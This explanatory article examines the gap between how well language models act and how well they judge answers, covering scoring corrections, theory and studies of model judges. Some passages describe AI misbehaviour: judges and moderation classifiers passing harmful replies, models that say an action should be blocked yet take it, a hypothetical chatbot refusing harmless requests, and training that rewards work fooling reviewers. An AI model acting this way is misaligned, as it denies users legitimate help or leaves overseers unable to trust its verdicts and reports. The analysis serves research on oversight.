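# Cases where AI systems behave better than they can judge

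## The two roles of a model, acting and judging, and how to compare them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to a request and can also judge an existing response. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in both roles. The model declined malicious requests, such as one for a script that exploits weaknesses in an operating system, and gave no harmful reply to any of the 1,442 tested. But it gave the wrong safety verdict on 15% of the finished answers to those requests, labelling some harmful ones "safe".

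A model acts when it produces an answer, program, refusal or other response. It judges when it labels existing content, for example as correct or incorrect, or as safe or unsafe. The same model can do either, depending on the text it receives. A tester might make it act by sending only the question "Which element has the chemical symbol Cs?", and make it judge by adding the proposed answer "cesium" and asking whether that is correct. When acting, the model has to find the right word among all the words it could write, whereas when judging it chooses between only two or three labels.

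A model judge is a language model that assesses the outputs of a model, which may be itself. Developers use model judges to grade benchmarks, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the results inform decisions about releasing a model. Judges also supply rewards in training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer DeepSeek had its V4 model score attempts at tasks that no simple rule can check, and trained the same network jointly to act and to judge. Online services use judges to filter content. One example is OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026).

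### Wrong verdicts and balanced accuracy

Testers score a verdict against the ground truth, a label that comes from software tests, known answers or human experts. A false acceptance is a verdict that passes wrong or harmful content, and a false rejection is one that fails or flags correct or harmless content. (Declining a harmless request is a different mistake, called over-refusal, and is a fault of acting.) The more common term "false positive" can mislead, because its meaning depends on what the researchers were looking for. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counts "correct" as the positive label, so its false positives are wrong answers that the judge accepted. When Collot and colleagues discuss detecting safety violations, they count the violation as the positive label, so a false positive is a harmless reply that the judge flagged.

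Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't distinguish between these errors, and a judge can raise its score by favoring the more common verdict. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 83 break the rules. The last row of the table below adds a judge that doesn't examine the replies.

| Judge | Violations missed, of 83 | Harmless replies flagged, of 917 | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
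|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 133 | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| B | 36 | 69 | 89.5% | 74.6% |
| Flags nothing | 83 | 0 | 91.7% | 50.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items that the judge rejects and the share of good items that it accepts. It does not depend on the mix of good and bad items, and any judge that ignores the content scores 50%. On plain accuracy, such a judge can score well if most items are of one kind. The F1 score, which many studies report, has a similar weakness. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the judge accepts). If 80% of the answers in a test are right and "right" is the positive label, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.89.

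### Correcting for chance

A judge that guesses gets half its verdicts right, on balanced accuracy. An actor that guesses at open problems gets almost nothing right. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 open problems and judges answers to such problems with a balanced accuracy of 75%. The raw scores lie five points apart and suggest that the model is about equally good in both roles. To put them on one scale, subtract the score that guessing would earn and divide by the room that guessing leaves:

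corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For acting this gives (0.80 − 0) / 1 = 0.80. For judging it gives (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5.

The generator-verifier gap is the judging score minus the acting score. It is positive when the model judges better than it acts, and a negative value is called a reverse gap. Here the raw gap is −0.05 and the corrected gap is −0.3. The correction can also change the sign. If the same model had solved only 60 problems, the raw gap would be 0.15 and the corrected gap would be −0.1.

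The corrected score can be read as the share of items a model gets right without guessing. A judge that identifies the correct answer on half the items and guesses at random between two options on the rest will score 75% on average, which corrects to 50%. Collot and colleagues show that a judge's corrected score also equals Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing defined as twice the balanced accuracy minus one, and that J is the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences. If a share x of a chatbot's replies is harmful, a judge that catches a share t of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones will flag tx + f(1 − x) of all replies. When two chatbots differ in x, the reported difference is the real difference times (t − f), which is J. With J at 0.5, chatbots that are harmful in 20% and 10% of their replies appear five percentage points apart instead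 of ten.

Some gaps also remain positive after the correction. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4, since superseded, for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When asked instead to check a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.84 and its corrected score 0.68, for a gap of +0.18.

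Davidson and colleagues use a different correction, which can change the conclusion. They subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the likelier verdict, and they do not rescale the result. If one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a judge must then be right more than 90% of the time to score above zero, which is a sensible bar for usefulness. But when right and wrong answers are equally common, a perfect judge scores only 0.5, whereas a perfect actor scores 1. On the basketball games, the judge would score 0.34, and comparing that with the acting score of 0.50 would suggest a reverse gap.

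No formula of this kind corrects for differences in how hard the wrong answers are to spot. Davidson and colleagues give the example of naming France's capital, where "Banana" is a much easier wrong answer to reject than "London". A judge can reject "Banana" without knowing the capital of France, so the score no longer measures the share of items the judge knows and overstates its knowledge.

### Other quantities with the same name

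Several research groups use "generation-verification gap" in a different sense, so their results can seem to contradict a reverse gap when they don't. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the gain in accuracy from filtering a model's answers by the model's own verdicts. The model from the worked example might write 100 answers to a problem, 80 of them right. As a judge, it accepts 75% of the right answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Accuracy among the answers it keeps rises to 92%. This is a positive gap of 12 points by the measure in *Mind the Gap* and a reverse gap of 0.3 by corrected scores. Both figures are correct, because a judge can be weaker than the actor and still provide information that the actor's answers lack.

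The possible gain from filtering also depends on how accurate the model already is, since a model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore propose a relative version, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure how often a judge misses a right answer that the model has written. The model writes several answers to each question. They take the share of questions with at least one right answer and subtract the share on which the judge picks a right one. A large positive number here means bad judging, so a better judge lowers this figure but raises that of Song and colleagues.

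*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) measures both roles on the same scale. The model answers a question several times. Its acting score is the quality of one of those answers drawn at random, and its judging score is the quality of the answer it picks as best. Picking at random would give the acting score on average, so the comparison needs no correction for chance. A model that scores the same in both roles has therefore shown no ability to judge its own answers, and it can only score lower as a judge by picking worse than chance.

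### Reverse cases on single items

To tell whether a model fails to judge the very things it can do, one has to look at individual items rather than totals over a dataset. A reverse case is an item (a question, programming task or request) on which the model's own response is right but its verdict on the same content is wrong. Oh and colleagues call this "Case 1" and the opposite, a wrong answer followed by a right verdict, "Case 2".

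In the strict form of the comparison, the model judges its own response, so it can act better than it judges only through a false rejection, as when it answers "cesium" and later marks "cesium" incorrect. Many tests use a looser form, in which the model judges someone else's response to an item it has just answered, and false acceptances also count. A model that answers "Paris" and then accepts "London" is inconsistent. Accepting a flawed program or proof after writing a correct one is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because there are many correct ways to write them, and a model that has found one may still miss the flaw in another.

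The totals alone don't determine the number of reverse cases, where a model solves a problem but misjudges an answer to it. Suppose the model in the worked example judges one answer for each of its 100 problems, and half of those answers are right. It solves 80 problems and gives 25 wrong verdicts. At most 20 of the wrong verdicts can fall on problems it failed to solve, so there are at least 5 reverse cases and may be as many as 25. If solving and judging were unrelated, the expected number would be 20. A few reverse cases are therefore unsurprising in any imperfect model, including one with a positive gap, and it is more informative to compare their number with what unrelated errors would produce. Chance adds some more, because models usually choose their words somewhat randomly and may solve an item once but fail it on the next try. Oh and colleagues turned that randomness off.

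The choice of answers to be judged can also distort the comparison. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models graded answers by weaker models, and on the three datasets reported in most detail, every judge earned a higher F1 on the questions it could solve itself. But weaker models often get those questions right too, and judges do well on right answers because they lean towards accepting, so the higher F1 doesn't prove that knowing the answer makes a better judge. When Lin and colleagues split the questions further, the correctness of the judged answer affected the scores more than the judge's ability to solve the question.

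Their remedy is to record three facts for each question: whether the judge's own answer was right (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the answer it judged was right (A). They then compute the correlation between G and J with the influence of A taken out:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

A partial correlation of zero means that solving a question and judging an answer to it have no linear relation once the correctness of that answer is held fixed. Of two earlier studies, one reported a strong link between the two abilities and the other cast doubt on it. Lin and colleagues attribute this disagreement to both studies having looked only at totals.

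### Same model, same items

A direct test of whether a model acts better than it judges uses the same model and the same body of work for both roles. *When Verification Fails* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini solve science and mathematics problems and then accept or reject its own solutions. The model was deliberately chosen for its middling ability, so that there would be both right solutions to accept and wrong ones to reject. For safety, *Prefix Probing* (2025) asks a model whether a harmful prompt is unsafe and then has the same model answer that prompt with no further safety instructions. This design does not favour either role. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) presents the same scenario as a choice between "allow" and "block" and as a choice among actions. It finds the opposite pattern, in which models correctly judge that an action should be blocked but still prefer to take it.

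Comparing the same model in both roles requires keeping its reasoning mode the same, as well as its name. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has three modes, ranging from a quick reply without visible reasoning to very long deliberation. If the actor can deliberate but the judge must answer in one word, any difference in their results could come from the amount of reasoning as well as the role.

A weaker comparison uses the same model but gives it different items in each role. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of contest problems and gives the right verdict on 60% of a set of proofs that other models wrote. The model may judge badly, or the proofs may belong to harder problems or contain errors that nobody would find quickly. Song and colleagues note that when a model is right 99% of the time, its remaining mistakes are likely to be very subtle, so even on the same problems, the difficulty of judging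 depends on whose answers the judge receives. The GPT-4 Turbo result partly has this weakness, because the requests were the same in both roles but GPT-4 Turbo judged answers that older models had written.

The third comparison is between a chat model and a separate moderation classifier, a model trained to label prompts or responses as allowed or disallowed. The two are often related. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) lists several classifiers, including ShieldGemma and PolyGuard, that developers made by further training openly available general models. This training changes the network, so the classifier is a different judge from the chat model it came from. If a chatbot declines a request for bomb-making instructions and a classifier passes a reply that contains them, the classifier has made a false acceptance, which matters to anyone using it as a filter. Finding out whether the chatbot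 can judge that reply requires showing it the reply and asking.

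## Arguments about whether checking should be easier than doing

Many researchers expect a language model to judge at least as well as it acts, because checking a solution is often much less work than finding one. Wei gives the example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where solving a puzzle takes many trials but anyone can check a completed grid. Cook (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, yet a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

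NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so that some problems are quick to check but not to solve, but nobody has proved this. Davidson and colleagues remark that finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but their remark depends on this conjecture.

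*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, arguing that evaluating a finished text doesn't require the search through a vast space of possible texts that writing does. It predicts a larger difference in creative work, where a text has to be new as well as good.

### Use in proposals for training AI

The idea matters most to people who want to train AI systems on tasks they cannot do themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose that a user rate the outcomes of a system's behavior. One model learns to predict the ratings, and the system trains to earn high predicted ratings. The user has to evaluate the results but never has to demonstrate the task, so the proposal assumes that evaluating is easier than doing for many tasks.

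Some results are too long or technical for a person to evaluate alone. Leike and colleagues suggest that a person evaluating a novel could use AI assistants that summarize the plot or assess the character development, each trained by the same method as the AI that writes the novel. This works only if helping to evaluate a novel is simpler than writing one, since otherwise the assistants would be as hard to train as the AI that writes it. They describe the scheme as a form of iterated amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which people and AI assistants together train more capable assistants.

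Leike and colleagues also name yes-or-no questions as an exception. To check the answer "yes" to "Is this number prime?", one has to work out whether the number is prime. They expect checking to be easier than answering again when the answer comes with an explanation.

Christiano has defended the general claim from experience in research, arguing that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) adds examples from sports, smartphones, hiring and peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, so the real committees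 got only 39% of the way from that chance level to full agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can overlook the same flaw.

Leike concedes that some tasks are easier to do than to check. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that if reviewers aren't allowed to run a piece of code, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

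### Wentworth's counter-argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the intuition that checking is easier than doing rests on a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only the modest claim that where checking is easy, it is easier than finding a solution.

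His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will halt, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

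The example is sound, but it compares writing one halting program of the author's choice with checking whether any given program halts. One commenter proposed that the fair comparison was with generating every halting program. A computer can do this by running every program for more and more steps and printing each one that stops, although the commenter called it impossible. The computer cannot always tell whether a program missing from the list will appear later. So even if the author must eventually produce every halting program, the task is feasible, while the checker's is not.

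Another commenter gave the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two large primes immediately produces a semiprime, but recognizing one seems to require factoring it. In Cook's example, which runs the other way, checking is easy because the solver hands over the two primes, and it would be easy here if the author had to do the same. A checker could likewise demand a proof that a program halts, and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Whether checking is easier therefore depends partly on what the author must supply along with the work.

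### Borderline cases and hidden flaws

Christiano replied in the comments with the example of a pile of sand that has to be more than six inches tall. The person building it can make it twelve inches tall. A checker given a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to measure it, but could ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one whose halting depends on an unsolved problem, can say "try again".

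Rejecting anything that isn't clearly correct works for someone who commissions work, because the author can supply a clearer version. It doesn't help a judge that must label items as they stand. For example, a test might contain 100 programs that halt, 50 of them obviously, and 100 that don't. If a judge passes only the programs that obviously halt, everything it passes is safe to use. But it wrongly rejects the other 50 that halt, so its balanced accuracy is only 75%.

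Wentworth answered that an author may try to produce work that seems clear but isn't. The author then needs only one trick to succeed, so the checker has to withstand all of them. Checkers can also miss accidental flaws. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors suffice for any map for eleven years before one of them refuted it. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter argued that training may produce the same effect, because rewarding work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer.

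Christiano responded by applying the original idea a second time. It is hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out, so a second AI system could search for flaws and people could check its findings. He asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. Christiano answered that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice, and can settle disputes about software by carrying out the attack. He had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone pointed them out.

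A further objection is that confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. How much this matters depends on how many flaws the searcher misses. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are flawed and the searcher exposes 14 of them. Of the 86 programs that remain, 6 are flawed, so the share of flawed programs falls from 20% to 7%. But an author who can try programs on the searcher first may submit only flawed ones that it misses, and then passing the search is no evidence that a program is correct. Finding the miss rate requires experiments, such as those that ask models to find inputs on which a program fails.

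In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth described his underlying disagreement with Christiano as being about whether verification is generally easy. Christiano objected that he had claimed only that verification is easier than generation. A refrigerator may have faults that its buyers miss, but noticing them could still be easier than designing a better refrigerator. For model judges, a positive generator-verifier gap would support Christiano's claim, but a judge can be better than the actor and still be too unreliable to oversee it.

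### One right answer or many

When a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can find it can also judge a proposed answer by comparing the two. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) use this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* to show that generating an answer to such a question is at least as hard as verifying one.

Their argument assumes a perfect solver. Suppose instead that a model solves 80% of the questions and compares other people's answers with its own. If right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the questions, it accepts 80% of the right ones. It rejects at least 80% of the wrong ones, and all of them if it never makes the same mistake as the other author. Its balanced accuracy is between 80% and 90%, which corrects to between 0.6 and 0.8, against an acting score of 0.8. A reverse gap of up to 0.2 can therefore arise from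 ordinary mistakes in solving. A much larger one would mean that the model, when judging, doesn't use answers that it can produce. (Comparing is useless for judging its own answers, because a model that repeats its mistake will accept it.)

When there are many right answers, acting can become easier than judging. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to define. If one in ten possible responses is acceptable, random guessing produces an acceptable one after ten tries on average. Having many right answers doesn't always make judging hard, because the difficulty lies in how complicated the boundary is between right and wrong. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and checking the last digit is enough to identify one.

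*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes a related point about models that write their own grading standards. It is easy to write one acceptable item but hard to list them all, and a judge that relies on an incomplete list will reject any acceptable item the list omits.

### A model that always refuses

Safety is an extreme case, because a single response can be acceptable for every harmful request. Suppose a chatbot declines any request about weapons, poisons, drugs or hacking. Testers send it 200 harmful requests on these subjects, and it declines them all, for a perfect score. They then ask it to judge 200 finished replies to the same requests, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. If the chatbot goes by subject again, it labels every reply "unsafe". It is right about all the harmful replies and wrong about all the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Its acting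 score is 1 and its judging score, corrected for guessing, is 0, so the reverse gap is 1 point.

To act safely, the chatbot only had to stay well on the harmless side of the line between harmful and harmless content, without finding exactly where the line was. A judge has to put every reply on the correct side, including those close to the line.

The size of this gap depends on which requests are tested. On this test, unlike on open problems, a chatbot can earn a perfect acting score by declining every request, whatever its content. Suppose the testers add 200 harmless requests on the same subjects, such as how to keep rat poison away from children, and the chatbot declines these too. It now handles all of the harmful requests properly and none of the harmless ones, for an average of 50%, which also corrects to 0. The gap disappears once over-refusal counts as a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect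 record in *SG-Bench* came from malicious requests, so that record alone can't show whether the model makes fine distinctions between requests or is broadly cautious.

A chatbot that has to be helpful must also distinguish between requests, but it can respond to a doubtful one by answering the harmless part and leaving out the dangerous detail. A judge has to label the finished reply safe or unsafe.

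### Results from learning theory

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a result that seems to rule out a reverse gap. They turn a model into a judge by using the probability it assigns to a text. The judge accepts any text whose probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but wrong texts. On an equal mix of valid texts and errors, they show that

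acting error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total probability the training data gives them. If the last two terms are small, then when the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the actor is wrong at least about 20% of the time. A judging error of 10% means a balanced accuracy of 90% and a corrected score of 0.8, so the acting score can also be at most about 0.8. The theorem therefore implies that the corrected score for judging is at least about as high as the score for acting.

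A model could still behave better than it judges, despite the theorem, in two ways. First, the judge in the theorem consists of the model's probabilities, and the verdict a model writes when asked may be worse. Second, δ is not always small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. But a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, while its probabilities classify every other valid text as invalid, so its judgments are near chance. Its δ is close to 1, and the theorem no longer constrains it. Training a chatbot to refuse pushes it in the same direction.

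Other theorems describe cases where doing is easier than checking. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) considers a learner that sees only valid examples of an unknown language from a possibly infinite list of languages. It proves that the learner can always eventually produce only new, valid examples, even when it can never identify the language. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that judging whether a chatbot's outputs all belong to the language is as hard as identifying the language, and so is often impossible from valid examples alone.

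For example, suppose the valid items are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some unknown minimum upwards. A learner can produce valid items forever by naming ever larger numbers. But suppose it must judge whether a chatbot that outputs every whole number makes errors. If the lowest example so far is −5, that may be the minimum, which would mean the chatbot makes errors, but the next example may be −6. No number of valid examples can settle the question, but a single example labelled "invalid" would. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with labelled errors as well as valid examples, detection is possible for every such list of languages.

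These results are compatible with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues because they concern an actor with an easier task. Kleinberg and Mullainathan let the actor stay in a narrow part of the language, as the learner does with large numbers and the cautious chatbot does with refusals, whereas Kalai and colleagues consider a model that imitates the whole range of its training text. Karbasi and colleagues cite work in which generating with that breadth is sometimes as hard as identifying the language.

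Neither checking nor doing is always easier. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to recognize correct responses that it still cannot write. Conversely, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

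These theorems do not predict how well a particular chatbot will judge answers. A model that could judge an answer by solving the question may not do so, and only testing can show whether it does. Test results vary. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions more accurately than they had produced them. Chandak and colleagues found that models were about as accurate at judging as at answering on mathematics and general knowledge, though smaller models were worse at judging. However, they gave credit for judging only when a model labelled every answer option to a question correctly.

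## Tests that ask one model both to answer and to grade

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house. When researchers questioned it about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) suggested that such lapses reflect a general difference between models and people. People usually have to understand a kind of work before they can do it expertly, but a model learns by imitating expert work, so it may be able to produce that work without understanding it equally well.

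Their formal version of this hypothesis takes people as the yardstick:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is a score for producing work on task t, u is a score for understanding such work, and ε is a sizeable margin. If a person and a model produce equally good work, the person should understand it much better. A model can fit the formula and still judge better than it acts, so fitting it does not establish a reverse gap. In the tests on images, the programs that matched pictures to descriptions were more accurate than the program that drew pictures from descriptions, but West and colleagues counted the result as support because people were even better at the matching.

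For text, the study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 datasets, which included dialogues, summaries and common-sense questions. The models wrote responses for paid workers to grade, and separately chose the right response from a list. On 10 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at choosing, and on 7 of those both models did. But the scores for choosing depended heavily on what the wrong options were. In a test on news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well on both versions.

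The story about the house comes from a second set of tests, in which models answered questions about their own text. For example, a model might write a news article to fit a given summary. After people confirmed that the article was good, the model would try to pick that summary from a list. The models often failed. West and colleagues assumed that people would be nearly perfect at answering questions about their own writing, but did not measure this.

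### Grading answers to questions the judge has solved

Oh and colleagues had models judge single answers instead of choosing from a list. In December 2023 they put 905 trivia questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and the weaker open-source model Vicuna-13b, and marked the answers by hand. All the models except Vicuna-13b then graded every answer, including their own, as "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know". Each judge used a marking scheme it had written.

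GPT-4 marked about 7.7% of its own correct answers as something other than correct. The figure was 18% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for PaLM-2. Most of these are reverse cases in the strict sense, but GPT-3.5's share includes 141 verdicts of "I don't know", which withhold a judgment instead of getting it wrong. (Those 141 alone exceed 18% of the roughly 715 questions that GPT-3.5 solved, so the percentage may be a share of all 905.)

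PaLM-2 accepted almost everything, which makes its 4% look better than it is. The rates in this table are calculated from Oh and colleagues' published counts. F1 and balanced accuracy cover only the questions the judge had solved itself.

| Judge | Questions solved | Right answers accepted, solved questions | Right answers accepted, failed questions | Wrong answers accepted, solved questions | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
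|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 86% | 73% | 68% | 0.86 | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 79% | 78% | 20% | 0.85 | 79% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 91% | 89% | 84% | 0.88 | 53% |

F1 ranks PaLM-2 first and GPT-4 last, and balanced accuracy reverses the order. PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, so its verdicts on answers to those questions were barely better than guesses. PaLM-2 was also the only judge that scored higher in plain accuracy when judging other models' answers (70%) than when answering (66%). This doesn't show skill at judging, because accepting every answer would have scored about 71%.

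GPT-4's result is more informative because it shows that the model didn't judge answers only by comparing them with its own. A judge that did would make no mistakes on questions it had solved, but GPT-4's balanced accuracy on those questions was 79%, or 0.58 after correction for chance. Such a judge would also reject right answers to questions it had failed, but GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 such answers, about the same share as on the questions it had solved. Oh and colleagues call these verdicts unfaithful because they don't follow from the model's own answer, and suspect that the judge tends to agree with whatever it reads. Another possibility is that a model can recognize some answers that it can't recall.

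Some of the errors may have more to do with the marking scheme than with the facts. Vicuna often followed its answer with invented questions, and the judges labelled similar replies "incorrect" in one case and "I don't know" in another. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human marks on only 33% of Vicuna's answers, compared with 78% of GPT-4's answers.

### Whether a judge uses its own answer

Lin and colleagues studied the same question on a larger scale. Their eleven judge models, all since superseded, came from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini and Mistral families. The 21 tasks were 14 subjects from MMLU Pro (a multiple-choice test), three sets of school mathematics problems, and four sets of dialogue and writing tasks with human preferences as the ground truth. Three weaker models each answered the same 100 questions per task, so every judge had 6,300 answers to grade.

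The judges marked too many answers correct. On average across the three main datasets, the share they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct, and on the writing tasks it was 23 to 36 points higher. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports the same bias on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. Explicit marking criteria made the verdicts more accurate, which suggests that some of the errors came from uncertainty about which standard to apply.

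The two studies differ on whether judging is worse overall. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models were often less accurate at judging than at solving the same tasks. Zeng and colleagues had reported a similar drop earlier in 2025, but Lin and colleagues saw none. Lin and colleagues suggest that their judges had an easier task because they only had to say "correct" or "incorrect". They also compared F1 for judging with accuracy for solving, which may have hidden a drop because their judges accepted too many wrong answers. If accuracy is lower for judging than for solving before correcting for chance, the correction will widen the gap.

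For their main result, Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between solving and judging for each of the eleven judges on three datasets. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5, and they conclude that judging is largely independent of solving.

A judge that solved 80% of the questions and accepted only answers that matched its own would have a partial correlation of about 0.7, assuming that half of the answers it graded were right and that it never made the same mistake as the model that wrote them. The observed values ranged from 0.06 to 0.46, so the judges were not consistently grading this way. The values for the school mathematics problems are less reliable because the strongest judges failed so few of them.

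As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose having the model answer the question first, then putting its answer in the judging prompt as a reference for comparison. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, bringing it above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The rise shows that the judges followed the reference, but not that their verdicts improved, because tying a verdict to the model's own answer raises the correlation whether that answer is right or wrong.

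Whether the verdicts improve depends on how good the references are. In one problem, Leo has 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5, which leaves him with 17. A judge whose own answer is 17 will correctly reject a proposed answer of 11, but if the judge also got 11, using that as the reference will lead it to accept 11 and reject 17. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could solve more than half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. With this method, a model's score at solving problems becomes a good guide to how well it will judge, so developers can choose a judge without testing its judging separately.

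Comparing answers also can't expose bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models mathematical solutions that reached the right answer but had steps missing or out of order. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems, but the best judge, Claude Fable 5, caught only 83.4% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-5 caught 51.6%. The models often solved the problem first and then checked for a matching answer, a habit that comparing answers encourages.

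### Facts that models recognize but cannot recall

The clearest evidence that models can judge better than they act comes from tests of memory for facts. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten wordings of each. The training contained no questions. As training progressed, they tested whether each model could name the cure, accept the right one and reject a wrong one.

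All eight models learned to judge a fact before they could produce it. For a time, their judgments were well above chance although almost none of their own answers were right, so the gap remains after correcting for guessing. Further training closed the gap in most models. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This is probably because a weak memory can be enough to choose between "true" and "false" but not to produce an unfamiliar name.

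Their tests on GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 used real facts from 2002 to 2024 and showed a similar progression. The models could neither produce nor judge facts that rarely appear in print, such as old lottery numbers, but could do both for recent stock market prices, which appear often. The positive gap appeared between these extremes. For instance, GPT-5.4 judged basketball scores from around 2013 better than it recalled them. More reasoning did not noticeably improve either ability. Refusals can also add to the gap. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small version of the model, declined most questions about the rarer facts but still gave verdicts on them.

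Changing a fact produced the opposite pattern. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to replace the old answer with a new one, the models soon produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. On a test where the new answer is right and the old one is wrong, such a model gets full marks for acting but accepts both answers when judging, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its corrected reverse gap is 1.

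This may overstate the fault, since no training sentence stated that the old answer was false and a disease can have two cures. A test on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, avoids this ambiguity because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model can therefore be better at judging answers than at giving them when it has only partly learned the facts, and still accept wrong answers that used to be true or were true in a neighboring week.

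### Choosing a word and judging it

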